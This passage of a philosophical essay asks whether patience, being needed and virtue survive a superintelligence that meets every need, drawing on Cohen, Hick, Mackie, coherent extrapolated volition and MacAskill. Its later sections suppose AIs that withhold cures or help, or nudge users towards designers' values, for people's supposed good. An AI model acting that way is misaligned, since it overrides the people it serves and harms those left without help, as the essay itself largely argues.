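Her brother also believes in waiting calmly, but only because worthwhile things take time and people who fret tend to give up. His underlying principle is that people should stick to worthwhile aims. If the AI achieved his aims at once, he would have no use for patience and no reason to miss it. The siblings could agree about patience all their lives and then disagree about whether a world without it lacks anything. Each can use Cohen's questions to find out what would survive the change, but the questions don't reveal one deeper value that everyone who admires patience must share.

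Cohen's conclusion also allows people's beliefs to change a great deal. As Bertram stresses, it is about the logical structure of people's principles, not how people come to hold them. The woman's granddaughter could start from a different final principle. Cohen has shown at most that anyone who bases principles on facts is committed to some principle that no change in the facts can undermine.

John Rawls, whose theory of justice was Cohen's main target, thought that people should justify principles of justice by the general conditions of human life. He said that principles for all possible worlds would belong to "the ethics of creation", the reflections of a deity deciding which world to make, and he doubted that people could understand that subject. But if premise 2 of the present argument is true, a superintelligence would put people in a modest version of the deity's position, because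 they could decide how much delay, danger or scarcity there will be. They couldn't use a principle that takes delay for granted to decide whether to keep delay, so they would need at least some principles that don't depend on the facts they are choosing.

### One principle or several

A principle that rests on no fact can still lead to different actions as the facts change. Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, argues that facts about what is feasible, and what moral sacrifices it would require, affect how people carry out a fundamental principle but don't change its content. Following the philosopher Pablo Gilabert, Johannsen writes a qualification into such principles, so that they say people ought to do something *to the extent that they reasonably can*. Two fundamental principles can then favor different actions without contradicting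 each other.

This makes it much more plausible that only how people apply their values changes. Suppose a nurse believes in helping all her patients promptly and in letting each do what he can for himself. On a busy ward, she may have to feed a frail man his lunch because three others are waiting. If machines looked after the other three, she could let him take forty minutes to feed himself. She would be acting very differently while holding the same two principles.

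However, if a principle rests on no fact, any imaginable case can be a counterexample to it. Johannsen discusses Cohen's treatment of the objection that utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, would have to accept slavery if it made people happier overall. A utilitarian may reply that slavery would never do so in practice. This is a good answer to a worry about what utilitarians would actually do, but it doesn't answer the objection that extra happiness would be a bad reason for slavery even if slavery did produce it.

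The same applies to a world remade by a superintelligence. If reducing suffering were the only fundamental principle, it would be right to sedate everyone permanently, provided this minimized suffering. That would remain true even if no sensible AI would do it. Johannsen concludes that anyone who believes in a single fundamental principle will find that principle hard to defend. An AI that served only one value would be dangerous for the same reason, even if that value really was a deep one.

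### How much the last principle tells us

Some of Cohen's critics doubt that the last link in his chain is worth much. In *Cohen to the Rescue*, Pogge distinguishes two ways in which a principle can be sensitive to facts. Its content may mention facts, as "if people have to queue, they should take turns" does, or it may apply only when certain facts are true. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably allow fundamental principles of the first kind. But then the chain could end in a rule with an "if" in it, which would bring us back to the conditional reading.

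Kofman (2012) makes a similar point in *How Insensitive*. The principle that waste is wrong helps explain why people should turn off the lights in empty rooms, because it is more general and also covers dripping taps. But if someone bases a principle on a fact and can defend it only by saying that the principle holds if the fact is true, she has just repeated herself. Kofman thinks Cohen's thesis seems sound only because Cohen mixes explanations like the one about waste with empty ones like this.

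Kofman adds that even the deeper principles need many qualifications. A promise, for example, loses some or all of its force if someone made it under duress or if keeping it would cause serious harm. Each exception settles which value comes first in some possible situation, so a full statement of the principle would contain a long list of hypothetical facts.

These criticisms suggest testing whether a supposedly deeper value really is deeper by checking whether it covers cases that the original rule did not. "Don't make other people suffer for your convenience" covers new cases, unlike "If creatures face delays, they should wait calmly", and it would still guide people's behavior after queues had disappeared.

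A different reply is that the last principle might not tell people how to act at all. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, defend *constructivism*, the view that principles are valid because a suitable procedure produces them, such as an agreement that everyone could accept. They ask why anyone should follow such a procedure, and trace the answer back in Cohen's manner:

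- People should act on the principles that the procedure produces, because it is the best way to justify principles without assuming that there are independent moral facts.
- They shouldn't assume such facts, because nobody has a compelling proof that they exist or that they don't.
- That matters because people shouldn't build theories on claims that go beyond what they can plausibly know.

The last principle rests on no fact, as Cohen requires, but it is advice about how to theorise. If this is right, only a kind of intellectual modesty is sure to stay fixed, and people in a world without delays could apply the same procedure to new facts and get new rules about nearly everything. Ronzoni and Valentini admit that they have only sketched how modesty could lead to rules for action, and they think the procedure is better for ruling things out than for establishing what justice requires. No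 plausible version of it would permit torturing people for fun, and that prohibition doesn't seem to depend on the level of technology.

### Values that depend on valuers

The philosopher Sharon Street holds a more radical kind of constructivism. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argues from the fact that natural selection has strongly influenced what people care about. For example, nearly all parents think they have special reason to look after their own children. Anyone who believes that values are independent of people's attitudes has to say whether selection led people towards the truth about them. If it didn't, people's values could be right only by a remarkable coincidence. Saying that it did is a scientific claim, and Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants. She concludes that values depend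 on the attitudes of those who value things.

On this view, Cohen's chain still ends in a principle that isn't based on any fact. The woman who cares equally about everyone's suffering holds such a principle, but she might have held a different one if she had developed differently. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive bees, and thought unmarried women would then consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These women could trace their principles back as carefully as anyone else, and they would arrive at a horrible one.

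Street's view doesn't imply that an AI could make it right for women to kill their brothers by turning the women into something like bees. A woman who loves her brother can condemn, by her own values, what she would do after the change. But the changed woman could look back on the change and be glad of it with equal confidence, and there would be no standpoint beyond theirs from which one of them was right.

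People's attitudes can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a time. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to the fragility of living things, which must keep themselves alive. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes, for example, spits out a poisonous berry before it does harm. A superintelligence could remove much of this fragility by feeding and protecting everyone. But people kept loving sugar long after it became cheap and plentiful, so they would probably keep caring about food, safety and company even if they no longer had to.

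Other values come into being only through social practices, Joseph Raz argued in *The Practice of Value* (2003). Before opera existed, for example, nobody could sing an opera role well. On his account, such values can outlast the practices, because he requires only that a practice sustaining the value exists or once existed. A brilliant chess game from 1851 would still be brilliant if nobody ever played chess again.

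Perhaps no one would recognise that kind of brilliance, though, because people usually learn to do so by playing or watching chess. A value of this sort can remain correct after people stop understanding it. Raz also made exceptions to his thesis, including simple sensory pleasures, the beauty of nature and the value of people themselves. These are probably among the values least at risk from a superintelligence, as long as some people and some nature survive.

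### What people hold and what is valuable

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Ian Morris argues that people's moral values have already changed a great deal. He thinks that how a society gets its energy limits how many people it can support and how it can organise them, and that values which suit the organisation tend to prevail. Foragers mostly valued equality, while farmers mostly accepted hierarchies of wealth, rank and sex. People who live on fossil fuels have mostly rejected hierarchies of rank and sex but tolerate a good deal of inequality in wealth. If Morris is right, people in a society transformed by AI will probably come to hold whatever values suit that society.

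Morris generalises about thousands of years and many different peoples, so there are plenty of exceptions. Christine Korsgaard's reply, in the same book, would apply even without them. She distinguishes the values people hold from what is really valuable. Farmers may have accepted that wives should obey their husbands because farming societies worked better that way, but this doesn't show that wives should have obeyed. She also points out that people who hold a value think it is more than a useful habit, so a farmer who decided that he believed in obedience only because it helped his society work would already be losing that belief.

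Morris's history and Korsgaard's distinction are compatible. Like Inglehart's surveys, the history is evidence about which values people hold, and it doesn't show that a superintelligence could make cruelty good. But it should make people less confident that they can tell which of their own values are the real ones, since the man on the donkey presumably had no doubts about his.

A value could also remain correct even if nobody still held it. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala argues that human minds vary little compared with all the minds that could exist, because constraints limit them. For example, people can't merge their minds, rewrite their desires or hand over all their thinking to machines. Sotala expects technology to loosen these constraints one by one.

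Sotala draws an analogy to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala fears that minds free of human constraints would similarly lose humour, friendship and music, because minds without these burdens would outcompete those that kept them.

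The comparison depends on competition. Spiegelman's RNA shrank because shorter strands outcompeted longer ones, but someone whom an AI feeds and protects can keep her sense of humour without risk. So far, people with more food and free time have generally taken up more interests. Sotala mentions Nick Bostrom's proposal that a single authority, perhaps led by a suitable AI, could control this kind of evolution, but he doubts that it would work.

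Another of his examples does not involve competition. Someone who can edit her own brain makes herself slightly happier on a bad day. A little more happiness then seems attractive, and she may end up permanently blissful and interested in nothing. She would have agreed to each change along the way, even though she would have refused all of them together at the start.

### Asking an AI to find the deeper values

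If people's deeper values do stay the same, an AI might be able to find and serve them instead of the shallower ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about aligning a superintelligence, proposed something like this in 2004 and called it *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where their wishes converged.

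In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Almost anyone would agree that he would want box B if he knew that. It is much less clear what he would want after a thousand years of thinking, or whether he and his neighbours would agree by then.

In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong objects that the result depends too much on where reflection stops. Reflection of this kind ends when the improved person sees no need to change further, but this doesn't limit how much she has already changed. A drugged person who doesn't want to wake up also sees no need to change.

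Armstrong illustrates the danger with a game. In a version of it, two players each name a whole number from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower number in euros, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one receives two euros extra. Both start at 100 and take turns changing their numbers for as long as a change earns them more money.

| Numbers named | First player gets | Second player gets |
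|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | €100 | €100 |
| 99 and 100 | €101 | €99 |
| 99 and 98 | €98 | €100 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 1 and 0 | €0 | €2 |

Each change earns the player who makes it a euro or two, and the players stop only when neither can gain by changing alone. By then they have given up €198 between them. Someone who improved her values one step at a time, checking only that each step looked good to her at the time, could end up worse off in a similar way.

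Armstrong's main remedy is to tie the process to its starting point, so that the AI treats it as bad if people's values move very far from where they began. He also wants to stop the AI from steering people's reflection, though he notes that their values could still drift at random. He is more doubtful about letting the AI influence people only by approved means, such as relaxed conversation, because a superintelligence might be able to change anybody's deepest values that way.

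One reader replied that values can change a lot without becoming bad. He valued literature, democracy and the human species, but wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced them all with something incomprehensible, provided that they were happy and suffered little. His descendants' happiness is a deep value for him, and the things he would let them replace are shallower ones. But other people care about literature or democracy at least as deeply as he cares about happiness, so an AI would have to know which values each person held deeply before it could tell whether a change in values was harmless or disastrous.

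### Reflection without rivals

Reflection may itself depend on certain conditions. Some people who work on alignment hope that AI systems will compete for money and power on their owners' behalf, leaving the owners to think in peace about what they really want. Competition now pushes people towards whatever beliefs help them win, and it seems reasonable to expect that they would think better without that pressure.

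Others worry that the pressure kept people's thinking honest. Respect for evidence spread partly because societies that lacked it lost wars or fell behind in wealth, and many people still argue carefully because they want a good job or their colleagues' respect. If an AI guaranteed everyone's safety and income, a community could believe something absurd for centuries without suffering for it. It might even ask its AI to protect the belief from criticism.

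The historical evidence doesn't settle this. Competition has rewarded propaganda as well as science, and societies have often regressed because of violence and insecurity, which a good AI would reduce. No society has yet been so secure that its mistakes did it no harm. But if careful thinking does depend on competition, then premise 1 applies to the method that extrapolated volition would use to find people's deeper values, and an AI that made people safe could make that method less reliable.

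### Freezing values or following them

People who discuss alignment on internet forums sometimes describe the whole problem as a dilemma. An AI must either hold on to the values people have when they build it or follow those values as they change. If it holds on to them, it stops moral progress. An AI built to do this in 1700 would have kept protecting the slave trade. But if it follows the changes, it has no grounds to object when people's values get worse.

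One reply is that people's present values already include a wish for progress. Almost everyone who hears about the AI from 1700 is appalled, and they are judging it by their present values. So an AI that froze today's opinions about animals or prisons would serve today's values badly. Armstrong also argues that freezing may not be possible, because people have never thought carefully about most situations and so have no complete set of current values to freeze.

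This reply deals well with the first half of the dilemma. The second half is harder, because the AI has to distinguish progress from mere change, and people will disagree about which is which. It could check whether a change came about legitimately, or leave decisions to people and give them time to reconsider. It could also use Cohen's questions. Suppose people admired patience only because hurrying others caused distress, and they later stop admiring it. If hurrying no longer distresses anyone, their grandparents would have accepted the reason for the change. If hurrying still causes distress and people have stopped noticing, their grandparents would have been right to object.

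## Whether to leave some needs unmet

Some things people value depend on unmet needs, so the designers of an AI that could meet every human need might consider having it leave some unmet. Theologians have debated for centuries why God, who they believe could end all suffering, has not done so. Some answer that people could not develop certain virtues without hardship. If this answer justifies God's choice, it might also give a superintelligence a reason to leave some needs unmet.

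### A world where nobody gets hurt

The philosopher John Hick gave the best-known modern version of this defence. In his textbook *Philosophy of Religion*, Hick (1963) imagines a paradise that excludes all pain. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a bank that loses a million dollars to robbers fills up again, and a child who falls from a height floats to the ground. Nobody has to work, because no harm comes of not working. Hick says that courage would have "no point" there, and that people could not form the idea of kindness. If a wrong action is one that harms somebody, they could not tell wrong actions from right ones either. He concludes that this would be the worst of all possible worlds for developing character.

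Hick developed the view in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He thought people were more like children, whose parents want them to grow up well, than like pets, whose owners make their lives as agreeable as possible, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)*. God could have created people who were good from the start, but Hick held that virtue people earn through their own choices is worth more than virtue they are created with. According to Hemmingsen's *Soul-making and social progress* (2019), Hick offered this as a basic value judgement that no argument could establish.

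Some of Hick's picture is exaggerated. The murderer whose knife turned to paper still tried to kill someone, which is surely wrong. And people who never suffered could still be kind by adding to each other's pleasure, for instance by learning a friend's favourite song for her birthday. In Hick's paradise, gravity also has to stop whenever a child falls, so nobody can rely on the laws of nature and there can be no science. A superintelligence that cured diseases would not change those laws. This part of Hick's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to constant miraculous rescue than to a safer world.

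### Goods that need evils

The atheist philosopher J. L. Mackie had already analysed this kind of defence in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955). He calls pain and misery first-order evils, and pleasure and happiness first-order goods. A second-order good logically requires a first-order evil, as sympathy with someone in pain requires the pain. Not even an all-powerful being could produce the sympathy without the pain. So if second-order goods outweigh the evils they require, a good God might allow those evils.

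Mackie considers the objection that kindness is valuable only as a means to happiness, so it would be absurd to keep people miserable so that others can be kind. He doesn't press it, because a believer can plausibly deny that kindness is only a means. He also points out that a God who allowed misery for the sake of kindness would not be kind in the ordinary sense, since reducing misery would not be his aim. An AI that reasoned the same way would consider how much a child's illness benefited her nurses.

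The objection he thinks fatal is that second-order goods have opposites. Illness gives people the chance to be callous as well as compassionate, and danger lets them be cowards as well as heroes. If compassion matters more than pleasure, then by the same reasoning callousness matters more than pain, and a good God would want to eliminate it. A believer could reply that callousness and cruelty allow some third-order good, such as kindness growing in proportion to cruelty. But cruelty can also grow in proportion to kindness, and the believer would then need a fourth-order good to explain why God allows that.

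Believers usually answer that God is not to blame for cruelty because people choose it. Mackie asks why God did not make people who always freely choose the good. Whether or not his objection succeeds, an AI would be dealing with people as they are. In a famine some neighbours share their food and others hoard it, so anyone who kept famines going for the sake of the sharing would have to count the hoarding too. Nobody knows whether hardship produces more virtue than vice.

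Even if people need some hardship, they may not need much. Some people think that we could not recognise good without evil to compare it with. Mackie replies that if everything were red, we might have no word for red, but one speck of another colour would solve the problem. By this reasoning, a tiny amount of evil would be enough. Brian Earp similarly argues against Hick in *God and the Problem of Evil* that the need to develop souls explains some evil but cannot justify the type or amount that exists.

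### Bringing back a disease

These arguments suggest testing any hardship that someone proposes to keep by asking whether anyone would bring it back if it were already gone. Smallpox killed people for centuries and must have given those who looked after them many chances to be compassionate, but since its eradication nobody has suggested bringing it back for that reason. This question is better than asking whether to keep a hardship, because people get used to the hardships they have and may mistake familiarity for value.

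Hick's view does badly on this test. Hemmingsen argues that it commits Hick to leaving some crime and disease in place even if people could eliminate them, which Hemmingsen calls "highly counter-intuitive". The idea that earned virtue is worth more also has odd implications for raising children. Hemmingsen imagines a scale of moral maturity from 0 to 100, on which a better society might allow children to start at 10. If only the progress they make by their own efforts counts, this head start makes their virtue less valuable. But no sensible parent would teach a child to be selfish so that she had more progress to make.

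Hick has an answer to the disease test, but an AI could not use it. In the chapter of *Evil and the God of Love* reprinted as *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, Hick (1966) says that suffering is justified only because everyone who suffers will eventually share in an unending good. They will all enjoy the same infinite good, rather than being compensated in proportion to their suffering, and will see that it was worth what they went through. On Hick's view, this includes a child who dies of leukaemia. An AI that let her die so that her nurses could be compassionate could not promise her this good, so she would have suffered only for their benefit.

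The disease test gives a clear answer because patients do not agree to be ill, their illness is bad for them, and most of the supposed benefit goes to other people. Effort often differs in all three ways. A woman who digs her own vegetable bed gets the sore back and the satisfaction, and many people who could afford a gardener do their own digging. If machines had taken over all the gardening, some people would want to do it themselves again.

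A risk that someone takes freely is a more mixed case. A climber who refuses a helicopter accepts the danger to herself, but her young children, who could lose her, and the volunteers who will search for her in the snow haven't agreed to her choice.

Delay need not be bad. Richard Swinburne, in *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, treats delay and evil as separate things that God's good purposes may require, though he thinks the purposes that require delay also require evil. Few people would bring back a three-week wait for a biopsy result to teach patience, because those weeks are frightening. But many gardeners would turn down tulips that flowered an hour after planting. Whether a delay is bad depends on what someone is waiting for and whether she would rather not wait.

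### Letting the value go

The simplest policy is to meet the need and accept the loss of whatever depended on that need. This is clearly right for remedial values. The best argument for extending it to other values is that people in need have a stronger claim than people who would like to be needed. For example, a hungry man should not have to wait for dinner so that his neighbour can find meaning in cooking it.

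In 2008 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays, called fun theory, on what would make a future worth living in. In one of them, *Eutopia is Scary*, he says that a good future would make us uncomfortable because it would be better than the present, and complains that writers who invent utopias try to make them comforting and safe. If he is right, people's unease at a world without patience or home cooking is only weak evidence that something has gone wrong, since better and worse futures would both make us uncomfortable.

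The policy fails when it treats every value as a remedy for some problem. It would end the grandmother's Sunday dinner just as it would end the nurse's long nights on the leukaemia ward, although the dinner was never meant to cure anyone. The grandmother would lose the most, along with others whose place in the world depends on being needed. They are often old and may have no other way of being useful.

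It is also hard to say who decides whether to leave a need unmet. If a million families each buy a machine that cooks, each has decided about its own dinner, but nobody has decided whether people should keep cooking for one another. Most of the people who used to cook may have forgotten how by the time anyone raises that question.

### An AI that holds back

Under a second policy, the AI deliberately leaves unmet some needs it could meet, so that people go on needing one another. Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* explains why someone might want this. It discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels that is run by superintelligent machines called Minds and can produce more than its citizens could reasonably ask for. Yudkowsky complains that the human characters are hangers-on in their own story, like the children in the Narnia books when the lion Aslan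 does the important work. He would prefer superintelligences not to compete with people at the same activities.

In another essay in the series, "Free to Optimize", he suggests how an AI could be powerful without taking over people's lives. It could give the world better rules, which people could understand and use to plan for themselves, instead of answering prayers like a god. For example, it might make everyone's broken bones heal overnight. A girl who climbed a tree would still have to decide how high to go, and would still be sorry if she fell, but she would not be crippled. This would keep the dependable laws Hick thought people needed while removing much of the suffering he thought had to come with them.

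Better rules still leave open which needs they should cover, and leaving the wrong needs unmet can do serious harm. Suppose an AI could cure a boy's meningitis but leaves him to the doctors so that medicine will remain a worthwhile career. The boy may lose his hearing for the doctors' benefit. Holding back is much easier to defend when the person who goes without also benefits. For example, a pupil may well be grateful later to a teacher who wouldn't tell them the answer. It is also easier to defend when the worst result is something minor, such as a lumpy soup.

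Even where the stakes are low, if everyone knows that the AI could step in, people's need for one another lasts only as long as the AI refuses to help. The AI could make the need more secure by giving up the power to help, but then it could not help in an unforeseen emergency. Mackie discusses a similar puzzle about whether an all-powerful being can make rules that bind itself, which he compares to a parliament trying to pass a law that no later parliament can repeal. He solves it by distinguishing unlimited power to act from unlimited power to decide who will have which powers. A being could use the second to give up the first, but it would then no longer have both.

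If an AI gave up its power to cook, people would have to cook again, both in families who are glad of the help and in those who miss being needed. The AI or the company that built it would make this decision, and the people who need the most help would probably have the least influence over either.

### Needs that people create

People could instead keep difficulty in their lives by choosing it, which has the great advantage of not requiring anyone else to go hungry. John Danaher defends a version of this in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomes the end of paid work but worries that automation will cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. He favours a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and other activities with fairly trivial stakes. A chess club would count, so people need not live in a computer simulation. He thinks they could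 still develop real skills, virtues and friendships.

Danaher's proposal preserves difficulty but largely gives up on people being needed. Some of Bostrom's suggestions try to restore that too. Astral Codex Ten describes one in which a person pledges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, using technology to make himself sad if necessary. The climber then has someone to save from sadness, and the first person has been useful by giving her a purpose. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and offers a more natural example, a player whose community cares whether the team wins the World Cup. Bostrom also suggests religious rituals, since no robot can fast for someone on Yom Kippur, and honoring the wishes of the dead. If a hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can fulfill that wish.

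The man who made the pledge could drop it at any moment and end the need for the climb, so the pledge seems hollow. But many real obligations can be cancelled by someone. If a son promises to visit his mother on Saturday, she can tell him not to bother, but until she does, he is bound to go. The promise would be worthless if *he* could cancel it whenever he liked. So a need can be real even if someone could end it at will, as long as that someone is not the person who has to meet it.

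It also matters whether the need has any point besides making somebody feel needed. A couple who decide to have a baby create a need on purpose, but nobody thinks the baby's hunger is artificial. The mother wants her son to visit because she enjoys his company. The man with the pledge has no interest in Everest and would be happier if he had never made the pledge, so the climber is only rescuing him from a problem he invented for her. If she found this out, she might reasonably feel he was humouring her. World Cup supporters are closer to the mother, because they would care about the match even if the players didn't need a purpose.

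Some people would want their chosen difficulties to include real danger. A review on Astral Codex Ten discusses Bostrom's passing suggestion that there could be utopia-free zones, where no machine will come to the rescue. The reviewer imagines a climber in a crevasse who shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. If the AI saves her, the next climber will know the zone isn't really dangerous. If it doesn't, it lets her die while she begs for help, to honor what she wanted that morning. A safe word would not avoid the problem, since using it is another way of asking for help. The reviewer leaves open whether the law should permit zones without one. I expect most societies would forbid them, since doctors are seldom allowed to let a patient who asks for treatment die.

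Chosen difficulty can also harm people who did not choose it. The review raises the possibility that a utopia might have its own Amish, who farm by hand and go hungry if the corn fails. An adult could move there knowing the risk, but a child born there would go hungry without having agreed to it. The review also describes someone spending a century in a simulation as Napoleon. Eighteenth-century France had many starving peasants, and if the simulated ones could feel hunger, they would suffer for the sake of his adventure. Peasants who felt nothing would not suffer, but then nobody in his France would need him either.

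### Going slowly

The fourth policy is to remove one condition at a time, wait before removing the next, and keep each change reversible. One town might hand its cooking to machines for ten years while a neighboring town did not, and people who had lived in both could compare them. The best reason for doing this is that we don't know what it is like to live without delays or without being needed. Nobody has done it, and a thought experiment is a poor substitute for experience.

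William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, defends a related idea in an interview with Wiblin (2026). He proposes that society aim for *viatopia*, his term for a condition from which it can steer itself towards something truly good. His model is the American Constitutional Convention, which he says established a way of deliberating that leaves room for experiment, without fixing the outcome. He argues against aiming directly for a particular utopia, because philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian and locking in today's best guess could make its mistakes permanent. He also doubts that fixing obvious problems one at a time is enough, since people who do that may miss a threat to everyone's survival.

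Going slowly is a poor policy for emergencies. If a disease kills a thousand people a day, about 1.8 million people elsewhere will die during a five-year trial of the cure in one country. People who are ill can't wait and see the way comfortable people can. The policy is therefore best suited to changes that can be delayed with little harm, such as replacing a custom that most people enjoy.

It also depends on people being able to go back, which is hard. If the town switched off its machines after ten years, its ten-year-olds would never have seen anyone make a stew. People may also approve of the new arrangement because living under it changed their values. Keeping some towns as they were would help preserve the skills and provide judges whose values had not changed. But if the new way turns out to be much better, the residents of those towns will have gone without it for everyone else's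 benefit, and they should at least be free to leave.

Each town could reasonably vote on when to take the next step. But the vote would leave out children not yet born, and a healthy majority could postpone something that a sick minority badly wants. Giving individuals a right to have their own serious needs met at once would deal with the second problem, though it would also make the change happen faster.

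### How far an AI should encourage virtue

AI assistants will face small versions of the choice among these policies long before anyone has to make it for a whole society. If a man asks for a birthday poem for his grandmother, the assistant could write it, or first ask whether he would like to try a line himself.

MacAskill describes a spectrum of possible AIs in the interview. An AI at one end is like a hammer, which its owner can use to hit a nail or somebody's head. An AI at the other end has goals entirely its own, and helps people if they pay it or if it feels like it. Existing assistants are already some way from the hammer, since they refuse to help make smallpox. MacAskill would go a little further and give AIs what he calls prosocial drives, without having them promote a particular moral view. An AI might nudge someone towards something she would agree, on reflection, was better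 for her, or towards something that clearly benefits society and is little trouble for her.

This middle course would allow the question about the poem, because the man probably does want to be someone who writes to his grandmother. It would also allow an assistant to remind a student that she had meant to do her own proofs this term. Answering everyone slowly to teach them patience seems harder to reconcile with it. The users haven't asked for lessons, and Kupfer and Vigani disagree about whether patience is good in itself, which is the sort of moral question on which MacAskill does not want AIs to take sides.

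Wiblin objects that many people find the prospect creepy. They might not mind an assistant that nudged them towards values they already shared, but they would mind one that subtly altered its answers to suit designers with quite different philosophical commitments. The worry grows with the number of users because an assistant, unlike a friend, could give the same advice to hundreds of millions of people on the same day. MacAskill points out that a handful of companies now decide what AI systems are like, and he expects people to hand more decisions to these systems as trust grows. He sees this as a reason to take the character of AIs seriously, but it is also a reason to keep the nudges mild and visible, and to let people turn them off.

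Leaving AIs perfectly obedient has a drawback too. MacAskill thinks people tend to improve their values by dealing with others, and Wiblin adds that those who become powerful stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas. Someone who spent most of the day with an assistant that agreed to everything would be in a dictator's position on a small scale. An assistant that occasionally asked "are you sure?" might help them, provided it still did what they wanted when they said yes.
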